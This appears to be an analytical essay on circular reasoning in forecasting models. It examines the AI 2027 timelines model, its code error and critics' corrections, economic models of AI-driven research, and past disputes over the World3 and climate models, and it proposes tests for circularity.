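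The cause was a programming error. Lifland had meant the gain above 1x to grow by equal percentages, but the code applied that growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code gave 3.06x instead of 1.87x. According to the AI Futures Project, correcting this error alone moved the median date nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones of the project's own, moved the median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

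Lifland takes responsibility for the error, and the project says that running the model backward before publication would have revealed it. People tend to look harder for mistakes when a result looks wrong to them. A median of August 2027 was well before the 2030 that Lifland expected, but it was close to the scenario's March 2027, which may have made it look less suspicious. A model can end up restating a story this way even if nobody chooses any number to fit it.

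The forecasters preferred a more elaborate version of the model, which relied even more on guesses. It first estimated when AI would match the best human score (about 1.5) on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores but chose its ceiling of 2.0 themselves. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve had already nearly leveled off. With any ceiling below 1.5, the curve would never reach the best human score.

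The fit gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027, but the simulation instead used a separate guess from each forecaster. Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. The AI Futures Project replied that the fit had informed these guesses and that the write-up had listed them. It also largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, blamed time pressure, and dropped the step from its next model.

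After RE-Bench, this version extended the time horizon for about 18 months and then added a series of gaps, such as the step from small software projects to large ones. The median guesses for these gaps totaled 24.5 months by titotal's count. So before any speed-up from AI, more than half of the time after RE-Bench came from direct estimates about systems nobody had built.

A graph in *AI 2027* was more plainly circular than either version. It showed METR's data with a curve rising toward March 2027. The AI Futures Project drew the curve separately from the model and set it to reach a superhuman coder at roughly the time the scenario does, so its agreement with the scenario was no evidence for the scenario. Many readers could have taken the curve for the model's output.

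Later results could still test the curve, since nobody knew them in advance. Kokotajlo and Alexander presented new results as support for it, though Kokotajlo warned that it was far too early to judge. The project has since apologized for using the wrong curve and for a bug in drawing it. It adds that the model's own central path was lower in 2025, so the same results would have looked like stronger evidence for an early date.

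### What the original model left out

The model that replaced this one in December 2025 put full automation of coding about three to five years later. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model gave January 2027 if doublings got shorter and September 2028 if they did not, while the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the larger difference, of five years, roughly as follows:

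| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need scarce computing power | 1 year |
| New estimates, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of these years came from the time horizon growing more slowly than the old model's median inputs predicted. The rest came mostly from changes to the model's structure. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, which ignored that ideas get harder to find. It also ignored the computing power that experiments need. Both omissions made the forecast date earlier, and changing the inputs could not have corrected the second, because the old model had no input for experiments.

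To its credit, the project found and published these faults itself. Its forecasts have since moved earlier again because of measurements made in 2026, so the original date may be nearly right. Even then, the original model would not be good evidence, because someone can guess a date correctly and build a model to match it.

### Three methods with the same forecasters

The project used three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave basically the same answer, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied.

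Agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence if they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If each has a typical error of two years and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the average is 1.9 years, hardly better than that of a single estimate.

The correlation between the three methods is probably high. All three feed into the AI Futures Model, with the same projections of computing power and staff. Each also requires a guess about what a company will look like when it first has an Automated Coder. Making this guess ten times larger delays the date by about 13 months if time horizons double every four months, 17 months if uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and 15 months if revenue grows sixfold a year. Someone who expects the milestone in 2028 could easily, without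 meaning to, choose three guesses that each lead to 2028.

The forecasters themselves wrote that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, although they had done their best not to look at the results while choosing inputs. They named one exception, that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

The agreement has some value, since the growth rates of revenue, uplift and time horizons come from different data. But if the methods determined the dates, people who used all three should have moved closer together. Lifland observed that the gap between his and Kokotajlo's median dates for AI better than top human experts had stayed about the same. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in November was more informative than the agreement, because the measurement came from outside the project and so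 large an acceleration had been very unlikely under the model.

### Models that cannot produce an explosion

A skeptical model can be circular too. If it leaves out AI's contribution to AI research, it will never produce an explosion, so an economist can't cite the lack of one as a finding.

Anton Korinek co-wrote two 2026 papers that show how much this matters. In the model of the American economy by Korinek and colleagues, AI affects research mainly by raising output, a fixed share of which pays for research. In their extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, so research spending is also 32 percent higher. In data on past research, 1 percent more research eventually gives about 0.35 percent more ideas. The extra spending would raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but only over decades, and in 2030 the stock is just 0.6 percent higher.

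The extra output from these ideas can't cause explosive growth by funding more research. If 1 percent more ideas eventually raises output and research spending by 1 percent, the next round adds 0.35 percent, the one after that adds 0.12 percent, and so on, for a total of about 1.5 percent.

The paper by Davidson and colleagues differs in what it lets discoveries do and in how much research AI takes over:

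| | Korinek and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of discoveries on AI | None, because the researchers set AI's path in advance | Better software makes AI more productive at research |
| Automation of research | Through the goods and services that researchers buy | All software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere |
| Result | 0.6 percent more ideas in 2030 | A singularity within six years |

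Korinek can co-author both papers without contradicting himself because they ask different questions. Korinek and colleagues state that their model cannot generate singularities. They also suggest comparing their extreme scenario with accounts of very fast growth, including *AI 2027*, although their model lacks the mechanism that drives the plot of *AI 2027*.

Citing the 0.6 percent against *AI 2027* would therefore be circular, as would citing the six-year singularity in its favor. The singularity simulation begins with complete automation of software research, which is the hardest part of the scenario to explain. The useful evidence would be measurements of how much AI improves AI research, and neither paper can substitute for them.

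### Earlier disputes over World3 and climate models

Economists had much the same argument in the 1970s about *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book on the future of population, industry and natural resources that sold 10 million copies. The book was based on World3, a computer model run with many different assumptions. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, the model's persistent pattern was growth beyond what the planet could support, followed by collapse.

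A model can make collapse hard to avoid by assuming that technology doesn't improve, and this assumption can matter far more than the estimate of how much of a resource is left. Suppose the world has enough of a resource for 250 years at the current rate of use, but use grows 4 percent a year. The resource runs out in 60 years. With four times as much, it runs out in 93 years, so even a fourfold error in the estimated stock only changes the date. But if technology cuts the amount needed per unit of output by 5 percent a year, use shrinks by 1 percent a year. All future use then adds up to 100 years' worth at the current rate, so the resource never runs out.

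Critics found the same weakness in World3. In *Models of doom* (1973), Cole and other researchers at the University of Sussex found that continuing technical progress in finding and recycling resources and controlling pollution could postpone the collapse indefinitely. In *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (1974), Julien and Freeman objected to the model's many constants, its steady exponential trends in population and capital, and its long delays before society responds to a problem. Their title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. They thought the modelers had built his conclusion into the model, which then produced it as a result.

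The economist William Nordhaus made a related criticism in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), which examined an earlier model by Jay Forrester, the engineer whose work led to World3. Nordhaus complained that none of the model's relationships came from data, and he found that modest changes to its assumptions about population, technology and substitution made its projections much more optimistic. Forrester and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misread the model by comparing a relationship that holds everything else constant with historical data in which everything had changed at once.

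The World3 team also replied to the Sussex group. They said they had built the model to study general patterns of behavior, not to predict dates, and that their critics' confidence in technology was also an assumption. The second point is fair, since a model in which technology always improves fast enough can't produce a collapse. But choosing between the two models requires evidence about technology, which neither model provided.

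World3 has done better in later comparisons with data. Resilience, an environmental website, reports that Graham Turner in the 2010s and Gaya Herrington in the early 2020s both found that the model's standard run fit the record well. In that run, industrial output starts to decline only in the mid-2020s, so these comparisons mostly tested the years of growth. A model without a collapse could have fit those years too, just as several curves fit METR's early time horizons.

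Nordhaus later built one of the best-known models of the economics of climate change, and in 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck attacked such models on similar grounds. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, Pindyck argued that modelers choose important inputs arbitrarily and have almost no theory or data on how much economic damage severe warming would do. He considered the models close to useless for judging policy and thought they gave a false impression of precision.

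One of these inputs is the discount rate, which sets how much less people value a loss because it happens later. At 1.4 percent a year, a loss of $1 trillion in a century is worth about $250 billion today. At 5 percent, it is worth less than $8 billion. A modeler can therefore justify very different carbon taxes without changing any assumptions about the climate.

Pindyck's criticism applies to much of AI forecasting, where modelers also guess the inputs that matter most. But AI forecasters can find out fairly soon that a model is wrong, provided they record its predictions beforehand. Their models predict time horizons, revenue and uplift months ahead, whereas the damage from severe warming may be decades away.

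### How to test for circularity

The quickest test is to replace the model's equation with another that fits the past about as well. In the original *AI 2027* model, switching from shrinking to constant doubling times moved Lifland's median case by 20 months. It would have taken a long time to tell from data which was right. Starting from 15 minutes, the time horizon reaches 4 hours after 18 months if doubling times stay constant, and about 7 hours if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single AI system is often wider than the gap between those two figures.

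A checker can also change one input at a time to find the one that decides the result, and then ask where its value came from. Here that input was the 10 percent reduction in the time each doubling takes. Lifland later tried to estimate this number properly by judging how hard the different doublings would be before he knew what his answers implied for the model. He got a reduction of about 7 percent per doubling when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 30 percent when he compared tasks of weeks with tasks of years. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and the same reduction applied to every later one, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at 7 percent and after 15 months at 30 percent.

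Choosing inputs before seeing results, as Lifland did here, makes it harder to steer a model toward a preferred date, but only if the modeler keeps those inputs. Lifland settled on 8 percent for the new model, partly because 30 percent fit past data badly and looked too aggressive next to other trends. Those reasons are sensible, but the final number was no longer chosen blind. A modeler can deal with this by publishing the blind estimate and its result alongside the adjusted one.

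A modeler can also test a model by fitting it only to data from early years and comparing its results with data from later ones. The AI Futures Project did something similar after correcting its code. It collected six people's estimates of how much AI had sped up research in earlier years before looking at the corrected model's estimates for those years, and the two roughly agreed. The accelerating time-horizon curve also fit past data much better than before the correction, which the project attributed largely to luck. The project warns against relying too much on such fits, because METR's series is noisy and combines three sets of tasks with different properties.

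Even new data can be scored in more than one way. GPT-5 reached a horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, up from the forecasting model's starting value of 15. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system that set the starting value, the horizon was doubling about every seven months, in line with the long-term trend. Counting from the forecasting model's publication in April, the project calculated a doubling time of four months, in line with the faster recent trend. The four-month figure should be about 5.3 months, because the project counted 3.2 months between April 1 and August 7 instead of 4.2. Forecasters should therefore decide how they will score a result before it comes out.

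The last test is to exchange inputs with a critic. If a skeptic's inputs produce a skeptic's answer, the two sides disagree about the inputs and can look for data on them. If the answer barely changes, it comes from the model's structure. Jurkovic and Lifland could have learned this by exchanging inputs, since an 80-fold difference in their targets moved the date on the accelerating curve by only eight months. Korinek and colleagues did a version of the test when they ran their model with the public's answers about AI, but an exchange with the AI Futures Project would tell them more, because the project's forecasters expect discoveries to improve AI and the model has no input for that belief.

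### The case for publishing flawed models

titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objects to people treating them as rigorous research, attaching them to a story and making life decisions on that basis. In titotal's view, a model should have strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and extra complexity makes a poorly supported model worse. The critique offers no alternative forecast and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

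The AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid forecasting. Someone who enters law school is betting that lawyers will be in demand long enough to repay the cost, whether or not she has thought about AI. The project argues that if everybody has to make such bets, intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. It also agrees with planning for extreme uncertainty, but says that such plans have to include the possibility that very capable AI arrives soon.

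The strongest evidence for this defense is that someone found a mistake in the model. The project published its code and offered money for corrections, and within about two months of the scenario's release titotal had found that the research multiplier made no sense for past years. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. An intuition that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2027 could have contained the same mistake, but nobody could have found it there.

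The reception of *The Limits to Growth* shows the effect of publishing a model's details late. The popular version appeared two years before the full technical report, and early reactions owed more to prejudice than to any detailed examination of the model, according to Purvis's account of the reception, also titled *The Limits to Growth*. Economists at Columbia University dismissed the book as "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

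But this defense only justifies publishing a model, not citing the model's agreement with the scenario as support for the scenario. In the discussion of titotal's critique, one defender suggested reading the timelines model as a check that the team's views did not obviously contradict reasonable assumptions. Most readers would take a much stronger claim from a page of graphs and probability distributions. The project has since added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Putting the decisive assumption next to the graph, with the date each plausible value would give, would have helped readers more.
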